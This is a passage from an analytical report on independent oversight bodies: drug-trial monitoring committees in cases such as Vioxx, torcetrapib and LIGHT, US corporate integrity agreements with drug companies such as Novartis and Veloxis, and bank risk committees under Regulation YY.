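The overall risk was alarming even without the missing cases. The omission had more effect on a narrower conclusion in the original article, that the risk differed between patients who had a medical need for aspirin and those who did not. That conclusion would have reassured most people taking Vioxx, but Curfman and colleagues called it misleading.

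Merck said the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. The study had two such dates, 10 February 2000 for heart problems and 9 March for stomach problems, so the authors counted rofecoxib's benefits for a month longer than its main harm.

Accounts differ on who chose the earlier date. The 11 authors who did not work for Merck wrote that the company chose it after the committee asked for the heart analysis. Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the committee chose it. If he is right, the committee made a serious mistake, because it had no good reason to count the two kinds of event over different periods. Whoever chose the date, the authors could have told readers about the three later heart attacks. According to a July 2000 memo, at least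 two of them knew about these more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

The committee seems to have played no part in correcting the record. A committee's work normally ends with the trial, so its members would have had no say over the published paper. The FDA received the trial's findings in June 2000 and made the updated heart data public in 2001. The journal's editors saw those data but assumed that the three cases had been discovered too late for the article. They learned otherwise only in late 2005, from the July memo, which lawyers suing Merck had obtained by subpoena. Of these routes to the public, only the FDA's publication worked while people were still taking Vioxx, and even then the warning did not appear on the drug's label until April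 2002.

In another trial, Merck was testing rofecoxib against a placebo for the prevention of colon polyps. That trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping because of a significant increase in cardiovascular harm, which led Merck to withdraw the drug, sold as Vioxx, on 30 September 2004, as Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT*. Vioxx had sales of $2.5 billion a year. This committee had an easier decision than the first because, with a placebo as the comparison, nobody could explain the heart attacks by saying that the other drug prevented them.

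Someone who could see all of Merck's trials together might have acted sooner. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* cites a 2009 analysis by Krumholz of published and unpublished trials, which found that the danger was detectable as early as 2001. Merck told the FDA in December 2001 that one of its other rofecoxib trials had no monitoring committee. Figures the company had sent the agency that July showed that 29 patients in that trial had died on the drug and 17 on the placebo. A committee for a single trial sees only that trial's results, which is a good argument for the newer practice of having one committee oversee all of a drug's trials.

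Merck's directors later commissioned a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, to review the company's conduct, and the firm found that management had acted responsibly. Jay Gould, an outside securities lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*) that the finding could not surprise anyone, because lawyers are "not paid to be impartial". The finding may be correct, but a company that wants outsiders to believe such a review needs someone else to choose the reviewer.

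### ILLUMINATE: excess deaths despite better cholesterol

The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a drug that Pfizer hoped would prevent heart disease by raising HDL, often called good cholesterol. The trial enrolled 15,067 people with a history of cardiovascular disease or with type 2 diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. The researchers had planned to follow them for about four and a half years, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*.

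Patients on torcetrapib had better cholesterol levels but a 25% higher risk of a cardiovascular event, and more of them were dying. According to *Unravelling HDL*, their HDL rose by 72% and their LDL, the harmful kind, fell by nearly 25% compared with the placebo group. A doctor who followed one patient's blood tests would have seen the improvement but not the higher risk.

*Obicetrapib*, a review of a later drug, records that the trial ended on 2 December 2006 on the committee's recommendation. Half the patients had been in it for less than 550 days, about a third of the planned time. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points in cardiovascular events and 0.4 in deaths. In a group of about 7,500 people, that is roughly 90 extra patients with an event and 30 extra deaths. Thirty deaths spread over many hospitals would have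 been hard to spot.

The committee had several advantages that VIGOR's committee lacked. Heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease were part of the trial's main measure, so staff were already recording them properly. Both groups took atorvastatin, so only torcetrapib could account for the difference. The harm was also the kind the drug was supposed to prevent, so there was no benefit to weigh against it.

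Pfizer also had little reason to resist. If it had kept giving patients the drug after outsiders warned it of excess deaths, it would have risked ruinous lawsuits and had no realistic hope of selling the drug. ILLUMINATE is therefore better evidence that a committee can detect a hidden harm than that it can stop a sponsor determined to continue.

Research on this type of drug continued after the trial stopped early. Scientists later linked the deaths to side effects specific to torcetrapib's structure, and companies tested three related drugs in large trials, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

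### LIGHT: an early benefit that shrank

*The history of the pharmacotherapy of obesity* explains that the FDA approved the weight-loss drug naltrexone–bupropion in September 2014, partly on the basis of interim results from a trial called LIGHT. The trial was meant to establish whether the drug was safe for the heart, so its sponsor, Orexigen Therapeutics, had a legitimate reason to use unblinded data while the trial was still running. Problems began when the company made the data public.

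LIGHT had enrolled 8,910 overweight or obese people at increased risk of heart disease. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities*, a position statement by Brazilian specialists, gives the number of patients with a cardiovascular event after 25% and 50% of the planned events. Subtracting the first count from the second gives the figures for the period in between:

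| Stage of the trial | Placebo | Naltrexone–bupropion |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 59 | 35 |
| Second quarter of planned events | 43 | 55 |
| Total at the halfway point | 102 | 90 |

In the first row, the drug appears to prevent about 40% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Orexigen disclosed this result. In the second quarter, patients on the drug had more events than those on the placebo. At the halfway point, the overall gap was 12 patients, less than one standard error, so the figures were consistent with the drug having no effect on these events.

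The early lead was about 2.5 standard errors, far short of the 4.56 that the O'Brien–Fleming method requires at the first of five analyses. A committee following that method would have waited, but the investors and doctors who read Orexigen's announcement were not bound by it.

After the disclosure, the trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and Orexigen agreed. *Beyond Weight Loss*, another review, says the FDA interrupted the trial, but it too attributes the ending to breaches of confidentiality. By then, 64% of the planned events had occurred. The review describes the drug's safety record at that point as worse, with more non-fatal strokes, but too uncertain to draw a definite conclusion. *Obesity Medications and Their Impact on Cardiovascular Health* still calls the drug's effect on the heart uncertain.

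Almost 9,000 people had taken part in a trial that researchers could no longer use to answer their question. Nissen had earlier described a similar loss in ADAPT, a trial of whether anti-inflammatory drugs could prevent Alzheimer's disease. Its organisers ended it early in unusual circumstances, and he thought nobody could reliably interpret the resulting data.

A monitoring committee can't stop a sponsor from publishing results it already holds, even if the committee keeps its own meetings secret. Keeping the figures from the company is the better safeguard. An independent statistician could have sent the figures straight to the FDA, which could then have told Orexigen only whether the drug had passed. The company would still have had its approval decision, but no numbers to announce.

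### RECOVERY: a recommendation one day, a public result the next

RECOVERY was a British trial of several treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, including convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who had recovered from the disease. On 7 January 2021 the monitoring committee recommended that the plasma part of the trial pause recruitment of patients on ventilators. Recruitment of everyone else continued.

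A week later the committee saw no convincing evidence that recruiting more patients would prove a worthwhile reduction in deaths, either overall or in any group chosen in advance. It recommended that the investigators stop recruiting for plasma and finish following the patients they had. They closed recruitment and published a preliminary result the next day, 15 January, according to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*.

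This was an easier test than the others in one respect, because the committee reported to the chief investigators and no company's main product was at stake. But the investigators did more than they had to. They published the result along with the decision, so there was no period when a few insiders knew the answer and could trade on it, leak it or present it selectively. Their later paper also includes the dates and substance of both recommendations, so readers can compare the committee's advice with what the investigators did. Drug companies could do the same with little difficulty once a trial has stopped recruiting.

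### How often trials stop early

Famous cases are a poor guide to what committees normally do. Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008), in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, looked at 1,772 randomised trials published in eight leading medical journals between 2000 and 2005. Of these, 586 reported interim analysis, and 470 of those had a monitoring committee.

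| What happened to the 586 trials | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to the planned end or beyond | 457 | 78% |
| Stopped early for benefit | 53 | 9% |
| Stopped early for futility | 28 | 5% |
| Stopped early for harm | 22 | 4% |
| Stopped early for other reasons | 26 | 4% |

More than one trial in five stopped early, so committees and other reviewers did more than routinely let trials continue. The real share may be higher, because researchers may never publish a trial that ended early. Unpublished trials might also explain part of the difference between the numbers stopped for benefit and for harm, since a sponsor has more reason to publicise a trial that stopped because the drug worked than one that stopped because it hurt people.

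Many trials had no such protection, or at least did not report it. Of the 764 trials that counted deaths among their outcomes, only 54% mentioned any interim analysis. The FDA's 2006 guidance most clearly recommends a committee for trials of this kind, although most of the 764 would have begun before it appeared.

Committees can also do harm by recommending changes to a trial. Tharmanathan and colleagues found 28 trials, with more than 79,000 participants in total, in which someone recommended a change that could have biased the results. In 27 of them, the change was to the number of patients or events the trial needed. Such a change is usually harmless when it is based on combined figures for all patients, but members of a monitoring committee often know how each group is doing.

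In one of the 28, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol called CAPRICORN, the monitoring committee's advice led indirectly to a change that caused the trial to fail on its main measures. The committee told the organisers that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial was too small to give a clear answer on deaths alone. The steering committee then added a second main measure, deaths and cardiovascular hospital admissions combined. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, it allotted 4.5% to the new measure and 0.5% to deaths. At the end, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 3% for deaths and 30% for the combined measure. Carvedilol therefore missed both new thresholds, although the result for deaths would have met the original 5% threshold.

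These figures do not show how often sponsors follow their committees' recommendations. The review sorts trials by how they ended, so a sponsor that overruled a recommendation to stop would appear among the 457 that continued. US sponsors also have no general duty to announce a disagreement, which makes refusals harder to find. A notification rule like the one for British nuclear sites would let drug regulators count them.

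## Corporate integrity agreements: outside reviewers for drug companies that broke the law

A corporate integrity agreement is a contract, usually for five years, in which a health company accepts compliance duties and outside review as part of a settlement with the US government. The company signs it with the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG), which investigates fraud against federal health programmes. Drug companies typically sign one after a case about how they sold their drugs, for example by paying doctors to prescribe them. The reviewers therefore examine marketing and payments, and do little to assess whether a drug is safe.

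### What each side gives up

Many of these cases arise under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained from it by fraud. Bribing a doctor can lead to such a case because the prescription is often paid for by Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, or Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. The company pays to settle the claim, but it still faces exclusion, which would stop federal health programmes from paying for its products. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the company accepts the agreement's duties in exchange for HHS-OIG's promise not to seek its exclusion.

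HHS-OIG does not ask for an agreement in every False Claims Act case, and a company can refuse one. *HHS-OIG Year in Review*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, counts 15 new agreements and three refusals in 2025. HHS-OIG put the three companies that refused on its public Heightened Scrutiny list. Exactech, a Florida company, turned down a ten-year agreement in 2025. It probably had less to lose than most companies, because it no longer intended to do business in the United States under its old brand, according to BioWorld.

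### Why exclusion is hard to use against a drug company

Suppose a drug company has American sales of $10 billion and costs of $7 billion, and federal programmes pay for 40% of what it sells. Exclusion from those programmes would remove $4 billion of sales. Costs would hardly fall, because the company spends most of its money on research, staff and buildings, and little on making each extra pill. Its $3 billion profit would become a loss of almost $1 billion. Few boards would risk that to avoid hiring a compliance officer and an outside reviewer.

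But exclusion would also harm patients. Veloxis, a drug company that signed an agreement in August 2026, makes Envarsus XR, which kidney transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems. If HHS-OIG excluded Veloxis, patients on Medicare would have to pay for the drug themselves or switch to another. Switching may be manageable if another company makes a similar drug, but otherwise exclusion takes a treatment away from the people the programmes are supposed to help.

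The executives of a large drug company know this as well as HHS-OIG does, and can reasonably doubt that it would ever exclude the company. The threat is more believable against a small company whose products are easy to replace, so it is weakest against the companies whose misconduct can affect the most patients. The nuclear regulator had an easier task at Millstone because the reactors were already shut and it only had to withhold permission to restart. A drug company's products are already on sale and remain so unless HHS-OIG acts.

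In 2026 the health department gave a second agency the power to exclude companies: the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two programmes. The decision was announced in July and formalised on 13 October, according to the law firm Hall Render's *Articles and Blogs* (2026). A company that accepts years of outside review in return for HHS-OIG's promise not to exclude it will presumably want to know whether CMS will also refrain from doing so.

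### What Novartis had to do after 2020

On 30 June 2020 Novartis Corporation, the American arm of the Swiss drug company, signed a five-year agreement as part of two settlements. It agreed to pay $678 million over government allegations that it paid doctors illegal kickbacks as speaking fees between 2002 and 2011, and $51.25 million over allegations that it used charities to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs between 2010 and 2014, according to JD Supra's summary of the cases.

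In the charity scheme, a manufacturer gives a charity money to pay patients' share of the price of its drug. Suppose a drug costs $1,000 a month, of which Medicare pays $950 and the patient $50. Paying $50 gives the patient a reason to ask whether they need the drug or could take a cheaper one. If the manufacturer covers the $50 through a charity, the patient loses that reason and the manufacturer collects $1,000. Donations to a charity that helps patients regardless of which drug they take can be legitimate, so legality depends on how much influence the manufacturer has over the charity.

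The contract, published as HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2020), has detailed rules on Novartis's paid talks by outside doctors and its donations to funds. The doctors can speak for Novartis only by video link, and only in the 18 months after the FDA approves a new drug or a new use for one. For each such approval, Novartis can pay speakers no more than $100,000 in total and $10,000 each. Sales representatives may not suggest speakers, and the events may not take place in restaurants or include alcohol. Novartis also may not donate to a fund that covers only its own products, or obtain data that would let it compare its donations with its sales.

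These rules would be hard to evade by accident, but they are very specific to the last scandal. Most of them would not stop a company looking for a new way to influence doctors. The rest of the agreement specifies who inside the company has to watch for new attempts.

Novartis had to have a chief compliance officer in senior management who reported directly to the president. The officer could not be, or work under, the company's top lawyer or its finance chief. Those executives have to defend the company or protect its profits, so they may want some problems kept quiet. The officer reported to the board at least quarterly and could approach it at any time. If Novartis replaced the officer, it had to tell HHS-OIG within five business days.

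The board had to include an independent compliance expert, meaning someone who was neither an employee nor an executive. That member could question the other directors but could not outvote them, and the agreement puts more weight on a yearly resolution that every director had to sign. The resolution stated that the board had made "a reasonable inquiry" and had concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the compliance programme was effective. Directors who could not say so had to explain why in writing and describe what they were doing about it.

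The agreement required the board to send HHS-OIG a description of the documents it had reviewed and any other steps it had taken. A director who signed after reading only management's slides would therefore have left a record of doing so, which counters any incentive to know little that the words "to the best of its knowledge" might create. For two of the five reporting periods, the board also had to hire a compliance expert to review the whole programme, and HHS-OIG could reject its choice.

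The heads of certain departments, including the American pharmaceutical and cancer businesses, had to certify each year that their department was complying with the law and the agreement. They also acknowledged that the government would rely on these certifications. This makes it harder for a sales executive to claim later that compliance was somebody else's job. The weakness is that an executive may sign because subordinates have signed similar statements, which the agreement expressly allows as "sub-certifications".

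Novartis also had to keep a programme under which an executive involved in significant misconduct could lose up to three years of performance pay. It had to stop bonuses from encouraging sales staff to promote drugs improperly.

**Reportable events.** Novartis had to tell HHS-OIG about anything a reasonable person would consider a probable violation of the laws on federal health programmes or the rules on promoting drugs. It had to report within 30 days of determining that such an event existed, after a reasonable opportunity to investigate. Because the company made that determination itself, a slow investigation could delay the report considerably. But it had a strong reason not to conceal a violation altogether, because failing to report and correct one was grounds for exclusion.

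### Daily penalties and material breach

For lesser failures HHS-OIG could demand fixed penalties:

| Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Not meeting one of the main duties, such as having a compliance officer or reporting violations | $2,500 a day for each duty |
| Not hiring an outside reviewer, or withholding records from one | $2,500 a day |
| Refusing HHS-OIG access to records or premises | $1,500 a day |
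| Any other failure to comply | $1,000 a day, after notice |
| A false certification | $50,000 each |

Novartis would owe $912,500 in penalties for a year without a compliance officer. If it neglected all 19 of the main duties on the list for a year, it would owe about $17 million, less than 3% of what it paid to settle the speaker case. Fixed penalties are useful for making a company file its reports on time, since nobody has to argue about how serious the delay was, but they could not deter a company of this size from anything it badly wanted to do.

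The next step up is exclusion for a material breach. Material breaches include repeated or flagrant violations of the agreement, failing to report and correct a violation, failing to use an outside reviewer, and ignoring a demand for penalties.

1. HHS-OIG notifies the company of the breach and of its intention to exclude it.
2. The company has 30 days to put things right. If that is not long enough, it can instead show that it has started, is working diligently and has a reasonable timetable.
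3. If HHS-OIG is not satisfied, it can send a letter excluding the company for up to five years for each breach.
4. The company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge in the health department. Exclusion then has to wait for the judge's decision, but a further appeal does not delay it.

These safeguards are fair to the company, given what is at stake. They also let a company breach the agreement, receive the notice and still avoid exclusion by starting to comply within a month. The agreement has no sanction between the daily penalties and exclusion, such as a fine proportional to sales or a temporary ban on promoting one drug. HHS-OIG would surely find such a sanction easier to use than exclusion.

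### The independent review organization

A company under a corporate integrity agreement hires an outside firm, such as an accounting, auditing or consulting firm, to test its compliance and report on it. This firm is called an independent review organization. Under its agreement, Novartis had 90 days to engage one, and had to send HHS-OIG the contract, evidence of the firm's qualifications and a list of all the work the two had done together. HHS-OIG then had 30 days to object, and the appointment stood if it did not reply.

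The firm had to meet the independence standard in the US government's auditing rules and certify in its reports that it did. Novartis could dismiss the firm, but had to explain why to HHS-OIG within 30 days and hire a replacement within 60. HHS-OIG could force Novartis to replace a firm if HHS-OIG considered it unqualified, biased or negligent. The agency had to hear the company's side but had sole authority to decide.

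These terms make it difficult to hire an obviously unsuitable reviewer or to fire one for being strict. They do less about the reviewer's hope of more work, because a list of past jobs does not show which jobs the reviewer hopes to get. Millstone's one-year ban on later work was at least an attempt to deal with this pressure, which members of data monitoring committees also face.

The reviews at Novartis had three parts. The firm assessed the company's systems and policies in two of the five reporting periods, and again whenever they changed materially. Every year it tested transactions from the areas the agreement covered, such as promotion and charitable support. HHS-OIG could also add up to three subjects a year, after consulting the company. This last part was probably the most valuable, because it let the reviewers look at practices the parties had not foreseen when they signed.

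Reviewers usually test a sample of transactions. If 2% of a company's payments to doctors are improper, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the improper payment. A kickback disguised as a speaking fee can come with a signed contract, a standard rate and an attendance list. The paperwork for a legitimate fee looks much the same, so a reviewer who checks documents against policies may approve both.

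The agreement partly makes up for this by requiring direct observation. Novartis had to have compliance staff or trained consultants accompany sales representatives on visits to doctors for at least 60 full days in each reporting period. Representatives presumably behave better when they are being watched, but the observers at least see the visits themselves and not only documents.

The firm sent its reports to Novartis, which sent complete copies to HHS-OIG with its annual report, its response and its plans to correct any faults. The annual report was due about four months after the end of the period it covered, so a finding about a payment made in January might not reach the government until the spring of the following year. Little Harbor, by contrast, had to report to the nuclear regulator and the company at the same time. HHS-OIG could question the reviewers directly and ask for the drafts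 they had exchanged with Novartis, which would expose any softening of the findings, but officials would need a reason to suspect that the drafts were worth requesting.

### The 2026 overhaul

HHS-OIG presented a new template for these agreements at a compliance conference on 30 April 2026. It used a contract signed in March with Kinex Medical Company as its example, according to Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026). The most important change for boards is that HHS-OIG now requires a compliance expert in every agreement, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026). The drug company EyePoint disclosed this requirement in a company filing about its July 2026 agreement, and it also appears in the agreement that another drug company, Veloxis, signed that summer, HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026).

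The independent review organization carries out a prescribed set of tests, while the expert advises the directors on whether the compliance programme works as a whole. Novartis already had to hire such an expert in 2020, so for some drug companies the overhaul standardizes and tightens an existing practice.

| Term | Novartis, 2020 | Veloxis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer reports to | The president | The chief executive or the board |
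| Expert reviews the programme for | Second and fourth reporting periods | First and fourth reporting periods |
| What the board does with the expert's report | Reviews it | Reviews it and replies in writing, with plans to correct any faults |
| First annual report due | Within 120 days of the end of the period | Within 60 days |
| Site visits by HHS-OIG | Allowed | Allowed, with or without notice |
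| Material breach includes | Repeated or flagrant violations | Any failure for which HHS-OIG has already demanded a penalty, unless a judge overturned it |

The written reply is an improvement because directors can no longer simply note a critical report and move on. The new definition of material breach also leaves less room to argue about what "flagrant" means. That makes exclusion easier to justify before a judge, but exclusion would harm patients just as much. One protection has become weaker. HHS-OIG had an express right to reject Novartis's expert, while the clause on Veloxis's expert requires only that the person have no relationship with the company that would make a reasonable person doubt their objectivity.

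The new compliance officer must have enough standing to deal with other senior executives as an equal, and must not be responsible for any activity under review. Arnold & Porter say the officer must meet the board every quarter without executives or lawyers present. The Veloxis contract mentions such private meetings only as an example of how the board might carry out its oversight. Veloxis would be wise to hold them anyway, because a compliance officer is unlikely to criticise the chief executive in front of them.

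Near the end of its five years, Veloxis must also give HHS-OIG a plan that covers whether and how it will continue the compliance programme. This requirement addresses the risk that compliance will lapse once temporary oversight ends, though the company can still decide to keep very little of the programme.

The template is the first to mention generative AI. Under the Veloxis contract, the company must state each year whether it used generative AI in its compliance programme or to prepare its annual report, explain how, and verify that it checked the accuracy of anything the AI helped to write. This is much narrower than Barnes & Thornburg's description of the duty suggests, which is to report on AI use "within the organization". The clause does not require Veloxis to report any use of AI to write sales messages to doctors, though that could do more harm than a badly drafted report. The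 rule seems to be there mainly so that HHS-OIG can trust the reports it receives.

### Repeat settlements

Novartis's main American drug business signed its first agreement in September 2010. In November 2015 HHS-OIG and the company extended it by five years. Judging by the terms carried over into the next contract, they also added duties covering the company's dealings with specialty pharmacies. The 2020 agreement replaced it before the extension ran out. The company therefore agreed to almost 15 years of continuous supervision, though a single agreement normally lasts five.

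The dates make this a less clear failure than it seems. The speaker programmes in the 2020 settlement began eight years before the first agreement and continued for at most 15 months after it. Most of that settlement money was for conduct before the agreement. The charity case is harder to excuse, because the donations ran from 2010 to 2014, mostly while the company was under an agreement with an outside reviewer. HHS-OIG had already issued guidance on drug companies' assistance to Medicare patients in 2005.

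Novartis replied that it was committed to doing what was right. It also presented the new limits on speaker events as a continuation of changes it had been making for several years, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novartis Finalizes Settlement of Speaker Program Litigation with US Government*. That may be true, and the 2020 limits went further than a company would normally choose by itself. But the speaker case was brought by a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf, rather than by an outside reviewer. The relator, Oswald Bilotta, was also a party to the settlement. A relator had sued EyePoint too. People who know what a payment was really for can tell the government things that a reviewer with a sample of contracts may never learn.

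Pfizer signed a five-year agreement over much the same practice. The government claimed that Pfizer had used a foundation to cover the costs of Medicare patients who took three of its drugs. Citeline's *Pfizer Agrees To Oversight Of Charitable Assistance Programs In DOJ Settlement* noted that this was the second settlement in six months over drug companies' use of charities. An agreement with one company comes too late to prevent a practice that others have already adopted. Arnold & Porter point out that HHS-OIG also uses the agreements to tell the rest of the industry what it expects. Companies that read the Pfizer and Novartis agreements would know which donations to avoid.

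HHS-OIG's *About Corporate Integrity Agreements* describes the agreements' purpose as preventing future problems. Repeat settlements are weak evidence on whether they achieve this, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without an agreement. Comparing these companies with ones that settled without signing an agreement would be more informative, but it could mislead because HHS-OIG chooses which companies to ask for one. If it picks those it trusts least, they could reoffend more often than the others even if the agreements help.

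### The companies that HHS-OIG did exclude

HHS-OIG has carried out its threat against companies that treat patients. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) describes two cases:

- CSHM, which ran the Small Smiles dental clinics, settled claims about unnecessary dental work on children in 2010. It then failed to report problems with the quality of care and submitted false certifications from its compliance officer. In 2014 it accepted exclusion for at least five years.
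- Oglethorpe, which runs psychiatric hospitals, signed an agreement in 2021. Its own consultants later found that Medicare had paid it too much, and it did not return the money. In May 2026 the company, its founder and two other executives agreed to pay $32 million, and the company and its three top executives accepted exclusion for ten years.

Both companies gave up their right to a hearing. Susan Edwards, HHS-OIG's chief counsel, said the Oglethorpe case showed an "unwavering commitment" to protecting the federal programmes. The case shows that HHS-OIG will exclude a company that breaks its agreement, but it is weaker evidence that the agency would exclude a drug maker. Another clinic or hospital can often take over a patient's care, whereas a patented drug may have only one manufacturer.

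At Oglethorpe, as at Davis-Besse, someone working for the company had found the problem, and the people in charge did not act on it. An outside reviewer can make sure that such a finding reaches the government, but only if the reviewer hears about it.

Of the measures in the Oglethorpe case, excluding the three executives would work best against a large drug company. Patients lose nothing when an executive is barred from working for businesses that federal programmes pay, but the executive's career is probably over. Managers also have much more reason to believe that HHS-OIG would exclude one person than that it would cut off a major company's drugs.

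Prosecutors can make another usable threat. In August 2026 Veloxis agreed to pay more than $46 million over claims that it had paid kickbacks to promote Envarsus XR, according to HHS-OIG's *Veloxis Pharmaceuticals Agrees to Pay Over $46M* (2026). It signed an agreement with HHS-OIG and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back criminal charges as long as the company keeps its promises. Charges would hurt Veloxis badly, but they would not by themselves stop Medicare from paying for a transplant patient's drug.

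## Bank risk committees required after the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to require large American banks to have a risk committee. Its members are directors who oversee the bank's risk management, and managers need their approval for risk policies, whereas nuclear review boards and data monitoring committees can only advise. But directors also work for the shareholders, who may profit from risks that could cost the public a great deal.

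### Lehman Brothers and the limits it raised

Banks control risk partly with limits, which cap how much a trading desk or the whole bank could lose. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had been losing money on mortgage securities since 2007, and it raised its firm-wide limit several times as its position got worse. It went bankrupt in September 2008. *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), by the law professor David Wishnick, recounts the findings of Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner. Valukas concluded that Lehman's leaders "chose to disregard" signs from their own risk systems that the bank was taking excessive risk. The directors tolerated some increases in risk that they knew about and failed to get information about others. Unlike the top managers at UBS, they knew about some of the danger, so better reports would have solved only part of the problem.

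Shareholders of a bank close to failure also have a reason to gamble. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and owes $98 billion, leaving shareholders with $2 billion. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $14 billion. On average the bet loses $2 billion. The shareholders end up with $12 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, since they can't lose more than their original $2 billion. On average they end up with $6 billion, three times their original stake, while depositors and lenders face an even chance of a $12 billion shortfall.

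When a bank can't repay everything it owes, others often cover part of the shortfall. The US deposit insurance fund, which banks pay into, repays insured depositors, and the Federal Reserve may make emergency loans. A failing bank that sells assets in a hurry also pushes down the value of similar assets at other banks. Wishnick finds it hard to say whether Lehman's bets were against its shareholders' interests. If they weren't, a board that served the shareholders faithfully might have approved them.

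### Section 165(h) and Regulation YY

Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell proposed requiring risk committees at public companies in every industry, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors. Senator Christopher Dodd proposed requiring them only at large financial companies, to keep the financial system stable. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 mostly follows Dodd's version. It makes the committee responsible for overseeing company-wide risk management and requires at least one member with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. Congress left the Federal Reserve to decide how many members must be independent.

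The Federal Reserve issued its rules, part of Regulation YY, in 2014. It changed the size thresholds in 2019, after Congress amended the law in 2018. The rules now cover bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. A company that grows past that size has about two years to comply. Companies with $100 billion or more must follow nearly identical committee rules, and their committees also oversee liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot pay what it owes on time. Foreign banks with large American businesses have their own version of the rules.

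Under the Federal Reserve's text, the risk committee must:

- have a written charter that the board has approved;
- have no function other than risk management, and report directly to the board;
- meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its decisions;
- review a report from the chief risk officer at least quarterly;
- include at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm;
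- have a chair who passes a test of independence.

Before the crisis, some banks assigned risk oversight to a combined audit and risk committee. Such a committee can easily spend most of a meeting on the accounts, so the rule against giving risk committees other functions is useful.

The experience requirement probably changed more than the minimum of four meetings a year. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that the board committee in charge of risk already met more than five times a year on average. In about 69% of their observations, each covering one bank in one year, no independent director on that committee had ever worked in finance.

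### Only the chair has to be independent

The chair cannot be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the previous three years. The chair also cannot be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time, and must meet the stock market's general standard for independent directors. The other members don't have to meet any of these requirements. A chief executive who is also a director could therefore sit on the committee and help judge their own decisions, even though the regulation calls it "an independent committee of the board".

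Large listed banks have mostly outside directors, so few would fill the risk committee's other seats with executives. But even one executive could be a problem, because the chief risk officer may be reluctant to criticise the chief executive's favourite business if the chief executive sits on the committee hearing the report.

European Union law is stricter, allowing only directors with no executive duties to sit on the risk committee of a significant bank. British rules are similar. The Federal Reserve could have required the same, because Congress let it choose how many independent directors the committee must have.

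Wishnick mainly objects that even a fully independent committee would be independent only of managers. The stock market's standard is meant to protect shareholders from executives, not to make directors more cautious than shareholders would like. He read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banks under Federal Reserve supervision. Ten did not mention the bank's safety, its soundness or financial stability. JPMorgan Chase's charter, by contrast, requires the committee to seek to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks.

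Directors' pay also ties them to shareholders. In 2023 each JPMorgan Chase director received $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in shares, and members of the risk committee got another $15,000. At all the banks Wishnick studied, committee members received the same mix of cash and shares as other directors. He suggests the Federal Reserve could require different charters and pay.

Changing how committee members are paid seems more promising than changing the charter. A bank can add a sentence about safety to its charter without giving anything up, and directors who want to approve a risky plan can usually describe it as safe. Paying committee members only in cash would at least remove their personal gain from a successful gamble, though shareholders could still vote them off the board. Wishnick describes more radical proposals from other scholars. One, by Saule Omarova, would need a new law. It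 calls for a publicly chosen director who would observe the risk committee and take control of some decisions when trouble appeared.

### The chief risk officer's two reporting lines

The chief risk officer runs a bank's risk function. Under Regulation YY, this officer oversees risk limits for the whole company, monitors whether staff keep to them, and tests risk controls. The officer must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee and see that the company fixes the weaknesses promptly.

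The officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the committee. If the officer reported only to the chief executive, one person could stop bad news from reaching the board. An officer who reported only to the committee might be left out of the daily meetings where managers decide what to buy and sell.

A chief risk officer who bypasses the chief executive still has to work with that person afterward. Regulation YY does not specify who can dismiss the chief risk officer, whereas a bank in the EU cannot remove its head of risk without approval from the directors who supervise management. That protection matters most in a serious disagreement, when the chief executive has the strongest reason to want a different risk officer.

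The Federal Reserve also requires banks to have processes that keep the whole risk function independent, and to take risk into account when setting employees' pay. The chief risk officer's pay must be "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the company's risks. The rule doesn't set a formula for that pay, but a bank would find it hard to defend a bonus based on trading profits.

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to adopt a broader pay rule prohibiting bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but never finished them. When some agencies tried again in 2024, the Federal Reserve did not join them, and its chairman, Jerome Powell, said he did not understand what problem the proposal would solve. Without such a rule, risk officers may have to restrain traders whose bonuses reward them for taking more risk.

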